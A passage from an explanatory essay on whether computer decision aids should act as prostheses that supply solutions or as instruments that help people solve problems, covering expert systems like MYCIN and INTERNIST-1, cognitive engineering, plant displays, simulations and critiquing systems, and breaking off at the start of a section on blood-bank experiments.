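# Decision aids as prostheses or as instruments: whether a machine should solve the problem or help a person solve it

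## Expert systems and the origin of the distinction

A decision aid is a computer system meant to improve the decisions of a person who remains responsible for them. Examples include a hospital program that recommends an antibiotic and a control-room display that shows an operator how close a boiler is to its limits. In the 1980s, a group of psychologists and engineers who studied people at work with complex machinery distinguished two ways of designing such aids. Designers intend a prosthesis to replace human problem solving they think deficient, so it supplies a solution. They intend an instrument as a tool for a competent person, who still solves the problem. The names compare the first kind of aid to an artificial leg, which does the work of a missing one, and the second to a tool like a stethoscope, whose sounds a physician must interpret.

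The distinction came from cognitive engineering, a field that applies what psychologists know about thinking to the design of machines. It arose there because researchers in artificial intelligence had begun to build programs that gave expert advice, and automation had changed the work of the people in control rooms and cockpits who might receive that advice.

### Expert systems and MYCIN

Expert systems were programs of the 1970s and 1980s that drew conclusions from human experts' rules of thumb. Their builders interviewed specialists, wrote the rules as if-then statements, and added a general procedure, the inference engine, to apply them. Vicente (1987), in *The Role of Information Technology in Emergency Management*, takes MYCIN as the prototype. Researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN in the 1970s to advise physicians on severe bacterial infections. The physician answered typed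 questions about the patient, the symptoms and the laboratory cultures. The program then worked out which organisms were likely and which drugs to give, and attached a number to each conclusion to show how strongly the rules supported it. If the physician asked for reasons, the program displayed the rules it had applied.

Expert systems ran in a loop. Vicente reproduces one from a 1987 design for a system to help manage industrial emergencies, in which the engine picks a rule, fetches the data it needs from a database or waits for the user to type them in, draws a conclusion, displays its advice and selects the next rule. Nearly all the competence of such a program lay in its rules, which limited where the technique would work. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, Xerox PARC researchers whose 1986 review Vicente relies on, recommended it for tasks that were "fairly routine and mundane, not exotic and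 rare". They also wanted a specialist available who had solved the problem many times and had not just a theory of how to solve it.

Expert systems were only one kind of decision aid. Vicente put six forms of computer support in order, from the one that leaves most of the decision to people to the one that leaves nothing:

1. The computer passes raw data between the people involved.
2. It passes each person only the data that person needs.
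3. It processes the data into a form suited to each person's questions.
4. It also adapts that form to the current state of the emergency.
5. It gives expert advice and can explain it.
6. It makes the whole decision automatically.

The classic expert system is the fifth form, one step short of full automation. The user still makes the final decision about what to do.

Developers judged an expert system mainly by how often its answer was right. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods, then a researcher at Westinghouse, described the standard as a machine whose solutions are "usually" correct, meaning that the machine working alone is right more often than the practitioners who would normally do the job, also working alone. He cited as an example a 1979 evaluation by Yu and colleagues of how well the computer program MYCIN selected antimicrobial drugs.

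The standard followed from the goal of building a stand-alone machine expert, since the natural test of one is to give it and a human expert the same cases and count the good answers. A high score also seemed to show that the program would be useful in practice, because a physician who follows advice better than their own judgement will decide better. But this assumes that the physician takes the good advice and rejects the bad, which a test of the program alone can't show. Developers noticed that people often didn't take the advice. MYCIN never went into routine clinical use, and Shortliffe, its principal author, wrote with Langlotz in 1983 that excellent decision making by a program "does not guarantee user acceptance". But they treated acceptance as a separate problem, which they could solve by adding conveniences such as data-entry forms and automatic reports. Woods took the same reluctance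 as a sign that the designers had combined person and machine in the wrong way.

### From manual control to supervision

While AI researchers were building machine experts, engineers were automating control in power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) showed why this did not leave people with less to do, or less that mattered, even though that was the usual expectation. A designer who regards operators as unreliable and tries to remove them still leaves them the tasks the designer cannot think how to automate. They have to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced. Stabilising the process by hand takes manual skill, and diagnosing the fault takes knowledge and reasoning.

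Operators' work became less manual and more mental. An operator who once kept a temperature steady by adjusting a valve now watched a controller do it and, on the rare occasions when the controller failed, had to work out why. *Engineering 'Cognitive Systems'* (2017), an essay on the field's beginnings, quotes Jens Rasmussen, a control engineer, who wrote in 1986 that people were giving up direct control of the plant for "higher-level supervisory tasks" and for planning and maintenance over longer periods. Woods listed the new work as monitoring, planning and fault management.

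The change became hard to ignore in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while its operators misunderstood the state of the plant. In *Anomaly Response*, Woods and Hollnagel trace the beginnings of their field to studies of control centres, particularly nuclear ones, and describe the accident as a "fundamental surprise". The accident prompted international efforts to study how teams of operators handle emergencies and to redesign analogue control rooms with digital technology. Computers were therefore arriving in the control room just as operators had come to need help with thinking, and someone had to decide what kind of help the computers would give.

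An expert system was an obvious way to help operators, but Bainbridge had already set out others. Besides instructing or advising an operator, a computer can reduce the effects of the operator's errors, provide better displays, or take over some of the load when too much happens at once. Bainbridge thought that having a person only carry out instructions was a poor use of that person, because the computer could just as well trigger a more reliable device.

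### The joint cognitive system

Comparing these kinds of help requires knowing what counts as success. Erik Hollnagel and David Woods changed how that question was framed in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a 1983 paper republished in 1999 (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999). Earlier studies of people and machines had dealt mostly with physical and physiological matters, such as whether a person can reach a lever or read a dial. Hollnagel and Woods proposed studying cognitive functions instead. They defined a cognitive system as an adaptive system that uses knowledge about itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions. A person is plainly a cognitive system, and a machine might be one. They held that a person and a machine working together are certainly one when taken as a whole.

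Hollnagel and Woods rejected the habit of analysing a person and a machine separately, as if they were parts of a mechanism. Operators work from a mental model of the machine, and the machine's design likewise reflects assumptions about its operator. For instance, a program that asks for laboratory results in a fixed order is built on the assumptions that the user has the results and needs no say in the order. When such assumptions are false, the person and the machine work badly together, however good each is on its own.

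Woods applied the idea to decision aids in 1985, arguing that whoever installs an expert system has designed a joint cognitive system, intentionally or not. A joint cognitive system is a person and a machine treated as one unit and judged by their overall performance. A developer of machine experts regards the program alone as the system and considers it effective if its answers are usually correct, whereas Woods included the person in the system and considered it effective if the two performed better together than either could alone.

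An invented example shows how much the two standards can differ. Suppose practitioners working alone get 80 cases in 100 right and a program working alone gets 90. By the older standard, the program is better. Now suppose practitioners use the program and can accept or override each answer. They correct 4 of its 10 errors, but they also distrust 12 of its 90 correct answers and replace them with wrong ones. Together they get 90 + 4 − 12 = 82 right, barely more than the practitioners alone and well below the program alone. If a different arrangement of the same program let them correct 8 errors and spoil only 2 correct answers, they would get 96 right. The program's own accuracy is the same in both arrangements, so testing it alone would not reveal the difference.

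Applying the joint standard requires trials with real users, and the results hold only for users of that kind working in that arrangement. The standard does not favour instruments by definition, so the preference for them needs its own arguments and evidence. If a person and a machine do best together when the person simply accepts what the machine proposes, then that is the better arrangement by this standard. Woods allowed that an automated decision system is a reasonable choice where the problem is a dangerous environment.

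### How the two conceptions got their names

The two conceptions predate their names. Woods's 1985 article contains both, as two answers to the question of what a good consultant is. In the first, a consultant solves a problem that is beyond the person who has it, so the designer's tasks are to build better automatic problem solvers and to get people to call on them. In the second, a consultant provides information to a problem solver who stays in charge, and works more like a member of that person's staff. Woods argued against the first by describing a hypothetical computer consultant that leaves its user to gather data and filter solutions. He left readers to judge how closely actual products resembled it, though he noted that developers had built expert systems on this pattern and that commercial pressure favoured more of them.

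The word "prosthesis" had entered the discussion by 1987, when James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, published "Cognitive Aids in Process Environments: Prostheses or Tools?" in a double issue of the *International Journal of Man-Machine Studies*. Reason wrote "tools" rather than "instruments", and the vocabulary stayed loose for some time. The same issue included "Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine" (Roth, Bennett and Woods, 1987), a long study of technicians working with an expert system.

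The terms "prosthesis" and "instrument" come from "Explorations in Joint Human-Machine Cognitive Systems", a chapter by Woods, Emilie Roth and Kevin Bennett. Vicente cites it as a 1987 publication, but the book that contains it, *Cognition, Computing, and Cooperation*, edited by Zachary, Black and Robertson, came out in 1990. Vicente's own report dates from September 1987, so the text must have circulated among colleagues more than two years before it was in print. By Vicente's account, Woods, Roth and Bennett treated both kinds of aid as cognitive tools, with the prosthesis remedying a deficiency and the instrument giving a competent user a means of action. They also proposed judging an aid by whether it enlarges the range of problems that its user can deal with effectively. A high rate of correct answers doesn't establish this, since an aid could score very well on familiar cases and leave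 its user no better equipped for any others.

Vicente, who was working at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, applied the distinction to a project on accident and emergency planning. The project had chosen expert-system techniques for the part of its information system that was to hold the "intelligence". Vicente thought this was a mistake because industrial emergencies are rare and unstructured, the knowledge of how to handle them is spread over many people, and those people have to understand one another's intentions. These features made the problem unsuitable for an expert system by the criteria of Bobrow and colleagues. Vicente then went through the project's requirements, such as supplying each user with only the relevant data and keeping a record of messages, and found that the fourth of the six forms of support would meet them all. Vicente objected to an expert system as the overall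 design but did not object to one that did a single job inside a larger system, such as diagnosis, and warned readers against drawing the line between prosthesis and instrument too strictly.

"Cognitive Engineering: Human Problem Solving with Tools" (Woods and Roth, 1988) surveyed the field in the August 1988 issue of *Human Factors*, a leading journal. It presented cognitive engineering as an applied cognitive science that gives designers of person-machine systems principles to work from. The subtitle describes the person as solving the problem and the machine as the means.

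### AI assistants

The classic expert system has largely given way to the AI assistant, a program built around a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions. A person makes a request in ordinary language and gets an answer, a draft, a piece of software or a plan. Many assistants can also search for information, run programs and edit files, so they can carry out many steps of a task before the person looks at the result. Unlike MYCIN, an assistant does not rely on a hand-written list of rules and is not confined to one specialty. MYCIN asked the questions and the physician answered, whereas a person starts the exchange with an assistant and can redirect it at any point. Even so, the assistant often delivers a finished plan or piece of work for the person to approve. The same assistant can also look for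 faults in a plan the person has written, or work out its consequences, so "prosthesis" and "instrument" describe ways of setting up and using an assistant more than they describe the software.

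## The machine as prosthesis: the person gathers data and filters solutions

Vicente borrows Woods, Roth and Bennett's description of a prosthesis as "a replacement or remedy for a deficiency". The deficiency is in the user's problem solving, at least in the designer's view. In 1987 Vicente thought most existing expert systems fitted this description.

An artificial leg goes to someone who has lost a leg, but designers of expert systems often hadn't established what their users lacked. Woods thought that a machine shouldn't take over diagnosis just because practitioners do it less well than one would like. Diagnosis has many parts, and a person may do most of them well and one badly. Studies of people at work had found that operators stuck to a first assessment of a process, reasoned poorly about what would have happened if some event had not occurred, and failed to find and combine the data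 that mattered for their task. A ready-made diagnosis might not remedy any of these weaknesses. Someone who settles too early on one explanation needs help to consider others, and Woods asked whether a machine's own answer would widen that search or narrow it further.

### A consultation step by step

The hypothetical computer consultant that Woods described in 1985 works as follows:

1. The user opens a session.
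2. The program directs the gathering of data, usually by putting questions to the user.
3. The program displays a solution, which may be a recommended action or a list of possible diagnoses with a score for each.
4. The user may request an explanation, if the program can give one.
5. The user acts on the solution or overrides it.

Suppose a conveyor motor in a factory keeps overheating and a technician consults a program of this kind. It first prompts for the motor's current, and the technician measures it and enters a normal value. It then prompts for the condition of the air vents, which are clear, and the bearings, which are slightly noisy. The program displays two possible faults, a worn bearing (score 0.6) and failing winding insulation (0.3), and recommends a new bearing. If asked to explain, it lists the rules that connect a noisy bearing and a normal current with bearing wear. The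 technician decides whether to replace the bearing.

The technician also knows that the conveyor has run at half speed since Monday because orders are down. A fan on the motor's shaft cools the motor. At half speed the fan moves much less air, but the motor pulls the same load and produces almost as much heat, so it overheats. The program's rules were written before the factory fitted speed controls, so it has no question about speed and nowhere to enter it.

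The technician needs a trained ear to judge whether a bearing is noisier than it should be, but can enter that judgement only as an answer to the program's question. They can't choose the next question, propose another cause, or use the program to work out what would happen if the conveyor ran at full speed for an hour. They could run that test without the program, but then they would be solving the problem alone.

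The user of a prosthesis therefore gathers the data that the program requests and filters its solutions by accepting, rejecting or correcting them. Both roles exist because a program that can reason about motors still needs someone to take measurements and carry out the repair. These jobs could be automated with sensors and mechanical equipment, but Woods observed that designers typically leave them to the user. Woods argued that interface design then becomes a matter of using the person as the interface between the machine and its environment, rather than finding a good way to connect the machine to a person.

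Designers therefore make data entry easier for the data gatherer and provide explanations for the solution filter. But in the motor example, every rule the program lists could be sound and the conclusion still wrong, because none of them covers speed. Commercial developers sometimes had reasons to explain even less. Woods had met some who worried that a competitor could reconstruct their product from enough of these rule lists. Others feared that good explanations would teach a technician enough about diagnosis to leave and set up in competition.

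### Control of the consultation

The locus of control is the party that decides what is asked, examined and done next. On Vicente's scale of computer support, control lies entirely with the users at one end and entirely with the computer at the other. The expert system is harder to place because the user has the final word on what to do, but the program determines the course of the consultation until then, including which facts it considers. By the time the technician gets to decide, the program has reduced the problem to a choice between a bearing and the insulation.

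Woods held that control by the machine can seriously harm the user and the performance of the whole system. He cited research on health complaints and stress among people working at video displays, on structured office jobs, and on a steel rolling mill. This research gives reason for concern about machine control in general, but none of the people studied were consulting an expert program about a hard problem.

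Two 1980 studies by Alty and Coombs, which Woods also discussed, come closer, although they examined human advisers helping university computer users face to face. In the unsatisfactory encounters, the adviser was firmly in control, asking for particular pieces of information, thinking about them, and offering a solution with little explanation of how it was reached. The solution usually worked, but often for a narrower problem than the one the user really had. Woods saw a striking parallel with the computer consultant. However, the users in the more successful encounters were experienced, which may account for part of the difference between the two kinds of encounter.

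Users who dislike this arrangement may not follow the program's advice. Woods named control by the machine as one likely cause, but developers tended to treat this as the user's fault. A 1983 report by Mulsant and Servan-Schreiber, quoted by Woods, suggested overcoming the resistance by letting physicians enter the facts they considered important "even if they are not used internally". The technician could then enter that the conveyor had been running at half speed since Monday, but the program would still recommend a new bearing without using that fact.

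When a technician rejects a program's recommendation, the refusal doesn't show which of them is wrong. The technician may have seen that the recommended bearing doesn't suit the conveyor's speed, or may reject everything a computer recommends, including good advice. To tell these cases apart, a developer would have to find out how accurately users filter, meaning whether they refuse mainly when the program is mistaken.

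### Scores and decisions

Like MYCIN, many expert systems gave each possible answer a score. The user was supposed to act on the machine's solution, but Woods pointed out that a list of scores does not determine which answer is the solution. It might be the one with the highest score, or the one that matters most once the user has weighed the consequences. Several answers may score high, or none may. In a plant where readings change from minute to minute, the ranking may change too, and the user has to decide whether to act now or wait.

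Some invented figures for the motor show the difficulty. Suppose the technician can check only one fault today and must leave the other until the weekend. If the bearing is the fault and is left, the factory loses $1,000. If the insulation is the fault and is left, the motor burns out and the factory loses $20,000. If we treat the scores as probabilities, the expected loss is 0.6 × $1,000 = $600 from leaving the bearing and 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000 from leaving the insulation. The technician should therefore check the insulation first, although the program ranks it second.

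However, the scores may not be probabilities. Woods noted that the methods behind them usually supported only an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the answers but not the distances between them. The programs often displayed the scores as if the distances were meaningful. On an ordinal scale, 0.6 and 0.3 mean only that a worn bearing is more likely than failing insulation. The true chances might be 0.5 and 0.02, in which case the expected losses are $500 and $400 and the technician should check the bearing first. Both pairs of probabilities fit the same display but call for opposite actions, so the technician needs other knowledge to choose between them.

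### Responsibility and authority

If the motor burns out, the factory will hold the technician responsible. In principle the technician also has the authority to override the program. Woods doubted that users really have this authority when they can only accept or reject the program's output. He called the danger a responsibility/authority double bind, in which a person must answer for a decision they have no practical means of making. Woods expected users to escape in one of two ways. Some would always reject the output, finding or inventing reasons to consider the machine unreliable. Others would give up their responsibility and never override the machine, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. The technician has an obvious motive never to override, since if they fit the bearing and the motor overheats again, they at least followed the recommendation,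 whereas if they leave the old bearing in and it seizes, they ignored a correct warning.

Erik Hollnagel's chapter in *Human Factors for Engineers* (Sandom and Harvey, 2004) makes the more general point that any division of functions between people and machines also divides the responsibility. With a prosthesis, the designer has the machine solve the problem, but the organisation still holds the person responsible. Woods cited reports of the double bind from users of decision aids that contained no AI and from operators of automated industrial equipment, so it does not depend on how the machine reaches its answers. He gave no figures for how common it was.

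Users can also solve the problem themselves and compare their answer with the machine's. *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022) reports interviews with physicians who had tried an AI system that predicted risks and made recommendations. Some started from its recommendation, but a large proportion preferred to complete their own assessment first and then use the recommendation to question it. When they could no longer follow the system's reasoning, they often went back to their own view. They expected physicians to remain responsible for the decision. These physicians neither rejected everything nor gave up their judgement, so the double bind is a risk of the arrangement, not a certain result. However, at least one of them was using the system for the first time, and physicians may be less careful when they use it every day under time pressure.

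To compare answers, the user must do all the work the program was meant to save, and the skill this takes may fade with disuse. Woods called this arrangement redundant, because person and machine do the same job, and contrasted it with a diverse one, in which they contribute different things. Woods thought redundancy might suit problems caused by human inconsistency or lapses of memory, where a second answer would reveal a slip. But when both have reasoned carefully and still disagree, the user can't tell from the comparison which one is wrong.

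Vicente allowed the solution filter to modify a recommendation as well as accept or reject it. This should loosen the double bind if the user understands a solution well enough to keep the good parts and repair the rest. Woods quotes an account by Finegold (1984) of an experienced designer of integrated circuits who lacks that understanding when working with a program that lays out the wiring. The designer has to let the program do the whole job or do the whole job alone. If the program does it, it may leave five wires unplaced, and the designer doesn't know why it put the other wires where it did or why these five would not fit. Moving any wire to make room could upset something else, so the designer has to think the whole problem through again from the beginning, and the program may have saved very little work even though it placed nearly all the wires.

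Full automation avoids the double bind because it gives no one the job of approving each answer. A person used to regulate a steam engine's valve by hand. James Watt's engine had a governor with two metal balls that swung outward as the engine sped up, and their movement reduced the flow of steam. The governor both detected the speed and moved the valve, so no one had to gather data or filter solutions. A prosthesis replaces the person only as problem solver, and still needs the person to gather the data and filter the solutions.

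A physician who refers a patient to a surgeon generally hands over both responsibility and the authority to decide, and the surgeon examines the patient and takes charge of the problem. Woods used this comparison to question whether "consultant" was the right word for an expert system. The program solves the problem, as a specialist would, but it can't take over the responsibility, so the physician remains answerable for a solution the program worked out.

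### The "Greek oracle" in medicine

Some people who had built diagnostic programs for physicians came to a similar view. Miller and Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, argued that expert systems for diagnosis had not won wide acceptance partly because early developers had chosen an overambitious model of decision support. They were criticising their own project, which had produced INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in general internal medicine that a University of Pittsburgh team had been developing since the early 1970s.

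In the Greek oracle model, a physician turns to the program for advice, answers its questions about the patient, and otherwise defers to how it runs the consultation and what it recommends. In *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* (1991), Shortliffe wrote that Miller and Masarie had "correctly observed" two faults in this model. It made no use of physicians' special skill in observation, and it gave them too little control over how to apply the program's knowledge to a particular case. These faults closely match the limits on the data gatherer and the machine's control of the interaction. Shortliffe's agreement carries some weight because he was MYCIN's principal developer.

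The loss of observational skill is easy to see in INTERNIST-1. Physicians had to describe each patient in the program's own vocabulary, which grew to about 5,000 findings. *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis* (Miller, 2010) gives an example of what this vocabulary left out. A patient with acute appendicitis may first have pain around the navel, hours later pain in the lower right abdomen, and then a fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have had the lower right pain and the fever for a long time before the pain around the navel begins. A physician who heard both histories would notice the different order of events at once. The program could not represent that order, so the two descriptions differed only in whether the physician had entered the abdominal pain as acute or chronic.

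INTERNIST-1 was nonetheless a capable diagnostician. Miller and two colleagues evaluated it in 1982 on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and Miller describes its performance as impressive. The team gave up the oracle model for more practical reasons. A physician typically spent 60 to 90 minutes on a single case, translating the findings into the program's terms, typing them in and watching it work. The team also realised that few clinicians lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult. A physician stuck on one point doesn't need a machine to take over the entire diagnosis.

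It is unclear how much the oracle model itself kept physicians from using INTERNIST-1. Each case took an hour or more, which would discourage most physicians from using any program, however much control it gave them, and only people with an account on a computer facility at Stanford could run INTERNIST-1 directly. Miller and Masarie were giving their judgement as developers, and they had not compared versions of the program that differed only in who was in control.

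Their next program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), was faster and gave the physician more control. It used the same medical knowledge base, but Miller describes it as a toolkit from which a physician could get an answer in a few seconds to a few minutes. A physician could ask, for instance, which diseases produce findings much like those of acute gout. QMR also included a consultant program at the level of INTERNIST-1 for physicians who wanted one.

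## The machine as instrument: the person solves the problem with better means

Vicente explains that defining an instrument as a competent person's means of action depends on seeing expertise as the ability to adapt tools to a purpose. Skilled people can use a tool on problems its maker never considered. Physicians have used stethoscopes to listen to hearts and lungs for two centuries, and mechanics now use a version to find noisy bearings. The user of an instrument decides what to examine, in what order, and what the results mean.

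An evaluator can judge an instrument by Woods, Roth and Bennett's criterion, the range of problems that the user can handle. The evaluator would give practitioners a varied set of problems and compare how many they could handle with and without the instrument. The set would have to include problems that the designers had not prepared for. The evaluator couldn't score an instrument the way developers scored MYCIN, because a tool such as a stethoscope has no rate of correct diagnoses.

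The definition also assumes that the user is competent. Woods found the opposite assumption built into the computer consultant and thought it "almost always unwarranted". Usually the person and the machine each have part of the knowledge the problem requires, with some overlap. The person might be a generalist who draws on several specialised programs, or a specialist whose problem extends into a neighbouring field. But an instrument may do little for someone who lacks the skill to use it, just as a beginner with a stethoscope hears only noises.

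### What good human advisers do

In the 1980 studies by Alty and Coombs, advisers who kept control of the conversation gave little help with defining the problem and often solved a narrower problem than the user's real one. Woods called the problem they solved "proximal" and the real one "distal".

Suppose a biologist's program keeps stopping because it runs out of storage. An adviser in full control asks for the account name and the current storage limit, then raises the limit. The program runs, but stops again on a larger dataset because it saves every intermediate result, when the biologist needs only the last one. More storage solves the proximal problem but not the distal one of analysing the data without filling the disk.

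In the more successful encounters, an experienced computer user with a job to do consulted an expert on the local system. The two shared control as they worked out which facts were important and used them to define the problem better, and each had to step outside their own field to do so. In the storage example, neither the biologist nor the adviser could have found the better solution alone. The biologist would need to explain which results are disposable, and the adviser would need to explain how to stop the system from keeping them.

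People often can't say at the start exactly what they need. Fischer and Reeves (1992), in *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces*, criticised expert systems for assuming that they can. They cited a study of large software projects by Curtis, Krasner and Iscoe, in which the requirements kept changing even when a system had only one client, because the client and the developer both learned about the application as they worked. People also can't ask for a tool if they don't know it exists. To see how good advisers cope with this, Fischer and Reeves recorded conversations between customers and sales staff at a hardware store in Boulder, Colorado, which stocked more than 350,000 items. One customer wanted to attach a sign to a metal pole and wasn't sure how. Such a customer can describe the sign and the pole but can't name the right fastener, and has to work out with the sales staff what to ask for.

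Woods concluded that a good adviser takes part in solving the problem and helps the user to form and correct a plan. To do that, the adviser must be able to answer questions such as these:

- What would happen if I did this?
- Would it have side effects?
- How would it interact with something else I am doing?
- What is causing this effect, and how could I prevent it?
- What has to be in place before I act?
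- What will I have to deal with afterwards?

The program that recommended a new bearing for the overheating motor answered only the question about causes, and answered it wrongly. To help with the whole list of questions, a designer can build displays that show how a plant is working, simulations that predict the results of an action, or programs that critique a plan.

### Displays that answer the user's questions

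A control room may show hundreds of separate readings, and an operator has to combine many of them to tell whether the reactor is getting enough cooling. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, proposed that the computer should combine them. They noted that designers usually analyse imagined accidents in advance and store the resulting instructions. They wanted designers to instead give operators the conceptual models behind those analyses, along with the computing power to apply them to the plant's current state.

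Their model of a plant is a means-ends hierarchy, which describes the same equipment at several levels, from its purpose down to its physical layout. The table gives examples of each level for a power station and for the conveyor motor.

| Level | Power station | Conveyor motor |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Production targets and limits on dangerous releases | Moving goods at the rate orders require, without damage to the motor |
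| Balances | Power, and stocks of material such as water | Heat produced and heat removed |
| General functions | Heat transfer in the cooling circuits | Driving the belt and cooling the motor |
| Equipment | How a pump's pressure and flow depend on its speed | How much air the fan moves at each speed |
| Physical form | The location and layout of the parts | The fan's position on the motor's shaft |

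From any level, an operator can look up to see why the plant needs something and down to see how to achieve it. One function may have several possible means, as when either of two pumps can supply a cooling circuit, and one piece of equipment may serve several functions. The effects of a fault spread upward. A worn pump moves less water, so the circuit removes less heat, which changes the plant's heat balance. In an emergency, an operator would generally begin at the top and decide whether to put the plant into a safer state, such as a shutdown. The operator would then consider whether other equipment could restore the lost function, and would usually look for the broken part last.

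The computer supports this reasoning in several steps:

1. It tests whether the sensor readings are consistent with one another.
2. It checks them against the known characteristics of the equipment and against physical relationships, such as those between the temperature and pressure of steam.
3. It combines them into balances of mass and energy.
4. It compares the results with normal values taken from records of routine operation.
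5. It displays, level by level, where the actual state differs from the intended one.

For example, suppose 100 kilograms of water enter a boiler each second, 92 kilograms leave as steam, and the amount of water inside stays constant. The other 8 kilograms must be leaving some other way, unless a sensor is wrong. The computer can detect this discrepancy even if no designer imagined a leak in that place. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore held that such a system could locate a disturbance without depending on the designer's foresight. But this works only for faults that affect something the sensors measure, and the designer still has to foresee which quantities to measure.

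The computer presents its results as neutral statements about the plant and doesn't recommend actions or priorities. Operators decide which goals come first, and can draw on information the computer may not have, such as what maintenance is under way. When they plan, the computer can show which combinations of equipment would perform a function and which of them are available. Rasmussen and Goodstein still wanted automatic protection where events move too fast for people or the consequences are too serious, and they expected real systems to mix displays, advice and automation.

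Operators also need to know why the plant is designed the way it is. In a crisis, for instance, an operator may have to decide whether to override an interlock, a device that prevents an action in certain conditions. Engineering manuals usually explain how equipment works but seldom give the designers' reasons. When operating companies asked their suppliers for these reasons, someone often had to search the minutes of old project meetings because the person who knew had moved to another job. Rasmussen and Goodstein suggested storing the reasons in a kind of expert system that operators could consult, which would use a technique typical of prostheses as part of an instrument.

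The two engineers acknowledged that this approach spares operators from combining the readings themselves but requires them to find the right display or ask the right question. To help with this, the engineers proposed an alarm that draws attention to the function that has changed and leaves the choice of action open. *Decision Support in Supervisory Control* is an argument about design and reports no trial with operators, so it doesn't show whether they would find the right display in time.

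*On Applying the Skills, Rules, Knowledge Framework to Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1988) sets out principles for displays of complex systems, called ecological interface design. The framework distinguishes practised skill, familiar rules, and reasoning based on knowledge of how something works. The interface should support all three without forcing people to think harder than the task requires.

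The factory's display could have one bar for the heat the motor produces and another for the heat it loses. A technician who adjusts the load to keep the bars level is using skill. If the second bar drops and the technician checks the air vents for blockages because clearing them usually works, they are following a rule. If the vents are already clear, the technician has to reason about what else could reduce the cooling, and the bars show which side of the heat balance to investigate. A column of temperatures and currents would contain the same information, but the technician would have to do calculations even for a routine adjustment.

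### Trying an action before taking it

Vicente thought the most powerful support might be to let users view their problem in different ways, and that designers had barely explored this. One of his examples was a computer that predicts the effects of several decisions before the user chooses among them. He also mentioned an American approach to nuclear emergencies, presented by Jaske in 1985, that gave decision makers simulation models, a geographic database and maps.

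In a simulation, the computer starts from the present situation, the user specifies an action, and a model calculates what would follow. The user can then change the action and run the model again. Suppose a chlorine leak threatens a school, and an emergency planner first simulates an evacuation. The model predicts that the gas will arrive in 25 minutes and take 20 minutes to pass, while the buses need 40 minutes to load and leave. Many children would be outdoors in the gas. The planner then simulates keeping everyone inside with the windows closed, and the model estimates how much gas would leak into the building.

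The planner still has to decide which actions to try and how to weigh the results, because the computer doesn't propose or rank plans. If the best plan is to walk the children to a building upwind and nobody thinks of it, the simulation won't reveal it. The predictions can also be wrong if the model has the wrong wind speed or leak size, but the planner can often detect such an error by comparing the prediction with what happens next. If the gas reaches a sensor ten minutes early, the planner knows that some assumption is false before relying on the model again. Vicente also wanted instruments to give users better feedback about errors, and this comparison is one way to do that.

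### Critics

A critic is an aid that examines a person's own solution and points out possible errors. After the person proposes a solution, the critic reviews it against what is known about the situation, and may point out risks, suggest improvements or describe alternatives (Hagglund, *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, 1993). A critic therefore receives the user's solution as well as the description of the problem, which is all an expert system receives.

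Perry Miller (not the Miller who worked on INTERNIST-1) built an early critic called ATTENDING for anaesthetists. Irandoust (2006), in *Critiquing systems for decision support*, describes how it evaluated a plan. Together with the usual design of such critics, this gives the following sequence:

1. The anaesthetist describes the patient and enters a plan for the anaesthetic.
2. The program breaks the plan down into goals and smaller goals, such as making the patient unconscious and securing the airway.
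3. It works from the broadest goal downward and compares the choice made at each point with solutions that it generates itself.
4. It selects the differences that are large enough to matter and turns them into written comments.
5. The anaesthetist revises the plan or keeps it.

Suppose the patient has recently eaten and the anaesthetist plans to put them to sleep and ventilate them through a mask for several minutes before inserting a breathing tube. A critic could accept the general anaesthetic but warn that food might come up from the stomach and enter the lungs in those minutes. It could also mention the alternative of inserting the tube immediately. The plan stands if the anaesthetist has already thought of this and has a reason to expect trouble with the tube.

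A comparative critic, such as ATTENDING, works out its own solution and looks for differences from the user's. An analytical critic checks the user's work against a set of criteria without producing its own solution. JANUS, a program for designing kitchens, used rules to find bad spatial relationships, such as a stove too close to a door, but did not try to find every fault.

Comparative critics have trouble when a problem has several good solutions. If the user's plan is sound but very different from the program's, the program may report a fault where there is none. It can show that its own plan would work well but can't explain what is wrong with the user's. Irandoust also warns that people may gradually make their work more like the program's, which is useful in training but can discourage original solutions or make people too confident. This would give the program back some control over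 the solution, even though the person always goes first.

An analytical critic can be useful even when its knowledge is far from complete. A spelling checker, for example, finds misspelled words in a letter that it couldn't have written. Hagglund notes that a critic can also store the conflicting approaches of several experts and assess a plan by each, whereas a program that recommends one solution has to choose between them. But a critic that must judge any reasonable plan for a task is typically harder to build than an ordinary expert system, because it needs enough knowledge to produce a good solution and also to assess many others. A critic that is easy to build will therefore check for only a few kinds of error, and a plan that passes those checks may still be unsound.

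The same medical knowledge can often be used either to solve a problem or to help a person solve it. In 1983, Langlotz and Shortliffe described how to adapt a program that gave consultations so that it would critique physicians' own plans. A critiquing program doesn't necessarily require the user to gather data for it. Hagglund cites studies by van der Lei, published in 1991, which found that existing patient records contained enough information to generate useful comments. Some recent AI systems similarly weigh the evidence for and against a hypothesis that the user proposes.

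### The blood-bank experiments

Some of the best evidence on critics comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist may have to find out which antibodies in the patient's blood would attack the donor's red cells. The technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose surface markers, or antigens, are known. If the serum doesn't react with cells carrying a certain antigen, the patient probably has no antibody to it. The technologist rules out antibodies in this way until the remaining ones explain the reactions. Mistakes are easy to make because a patient can have several antibodies at once and some reactions are too weak to see.

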